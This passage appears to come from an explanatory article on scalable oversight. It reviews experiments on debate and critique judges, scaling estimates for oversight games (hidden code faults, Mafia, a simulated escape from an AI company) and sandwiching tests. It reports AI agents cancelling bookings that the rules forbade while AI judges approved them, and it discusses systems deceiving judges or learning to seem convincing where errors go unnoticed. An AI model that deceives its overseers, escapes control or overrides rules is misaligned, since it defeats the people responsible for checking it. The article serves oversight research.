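| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
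| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, so its size is uncertain. Where debate helped, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more of the right ones. Accepting wrong solutions is the kind of mistake that RLHF had made more common among human judges.

Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the successes and the failures. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the criticism instead of testing it. One judge checked the solution in 67% to 82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish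 a rule, as the researchers say, but both conditions are easy to check before relying on a debate.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A single critique can therefore replace several rounds with less work, at least for tasks like these.

The successful judges ended up within 3 points of the critic's score, in effect adopting its verdicts. The usual reason for still having a judge is that one who checks the arguments doesn't have to trust the critic. This experiment doesn't test that, because the critic always argued for what it had concluded. A critic that tried to mislead the judge would be a much harder test.

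### What happens as the gap grows?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer. In the first, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects the code. In the second, Mafia, players try to find the secret killer among them. The third is a simulated escape from an AI company, and the fourth is a debate before a judge. The researchers rated each model separately in both roles and compared those ratings with its rating on a public chatbot leaderboard, which they used to measure general ability.

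They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 rating points stronger than the overseer. On such a scale, the stronger side should win about 91% of direct comparisons. They allowed the overseer to work in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so errors accumulate as they do when a judge checks a long argument step by step. With the best number of stages, the estimates were:

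| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate's large apparent lead over the other games mostly reflects its higher baseline, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. Debate is therefore estimated to help very little at this gap in strength, and the estimates are worse for still stronger systems.

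The debates gave a more encouraging result. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, judges did better as their general ability rose, while stronger debaters were no more successful at deceiving them. On another set of questions, neither the judge's nor the debater's ability made much difference. Engels and colleagues calculated the percentages from straight lines fitted to the results of early-2025 models, which tried to deceive only because they were instructed to. The percentages are better evidence that a method can lose its value as the gap widens than of how wide the gap must be for that to happen.

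### How can researchers test a judging method?

Researchers usually test a weaker judge on questions whose answers experts know but the judge hasn't been shown. They measure how often the judge is right alone, then with the help of a critique or a debate. If the help brings the judge's accuracy close to the experts', the method has worked on those questions. This test is sometimes called *sandwiching*, because the system's ability lies between the judge's and the experts'.

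A good test counts approved mistakes and rejected correct answers separately, since a method can reduce one by increasing the other. It should also let a system train against the judge and then measure the judge's accuracy again. In Wen and colleagues' programming test, people were right about 69% of the time before RLHF and 54% afterwards, so the first measurement alone would have been misleading.

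A judge's consistency is a poor reason to trust it. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had AI agents handle 2,160 customer requests to an airline or a shop. An AI judge that read each conversation twice gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2% of cases. In 11 conversations that people had checked, the agent changed a customer's records when the rules forbade it, for instance by cancelling a booking that could not be cancelled. The judge approved at least 10 of the 11, perhaps because the conversations had gone smoothly. A stronger judge approved six. When given the company's rules, the stronger judge rejected all 11, but it also rejected most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly, so counting only the forbidden changes would have made it look perfect.

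A simple program also caught all 11 by comparing whether a change was expected with whether one had been made. It relied on the benchmark's answer key to tell whether a change was expected, so a company without such a key could not use it in this form.

Questions with known answers can also test whether winning debates is a sign of ability. Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, staged 5,500 debates between 11 language models on 50 exam questions. One model defended the official answer while the other proposed and defended a different one, and the judge did not know which was official. The ranking by debates won was similar to the ranking by exam score. Training one model on the exam questions raised its score from 50% to 82% but made it worse in debates, so memorised answers were little help in debating. Cao and Zhao also report that weaker judges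 could reliably identify the stronger debaters.

That is useful for ranking systems, but identifying the stronger debater is different from identifying the right answer. Each model argued against the official answer in half its debates, where winning meant persuading the judge to reject an answer that was usually correct. A system that was unusually good at misleading judges would therefore rise in this ranking.

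### Why success may not carry over

Questions with known answers are ones that people have already answered, so their solutions probably use ideas that experts can explain and a critic can convey to a beginner. The reason an answer is right may be much harder to explain when no expert has found it. The tests also tend to weaken the judge artificially, by limiting time or withholding a text. Pointing to the right paragraph can help a judge who lacks time, but it may not help one who lacks the necessary concepts.

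The critic may not help on such questions either. Training a critic usually depends on examples where someone knew which criticisms were justified. Where nobody knows, the critic may lose its advantage over the judge, and in Elasky and colleagues' experiment debate did not help without that advantage. Systems may also have learned to be accurate on the kinds of question where people could catch their errors, and only to be convincing on the rest.

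To bring the tests closer to the real questions, researchers could sort questions with known answers by how few experts can answer them, then check whether the judges' accuracy holds up as the questions get harder. If accuracy falls steadily, that is a reason to distrust the method on questions harder than those tested. The case for using it there is stronger if accuracy stays high, although doing so is still an extrapolation.

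Researchers could also record judges' verdicts before anyone knows the answer. For example, before OpenAI released the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture that Huiberts and Kalai wrote about in November 2026, researchers could have had two systems argue for and against the conjecture in front of mathematicians and recorded the verdicts. A few dozen questions like this would test judges on matters that no expert could settle at the time. But this test only works for questions that later turn out to have a checkable answer. The choice between two research plans may never have one, because usually only one of them gets carried out.
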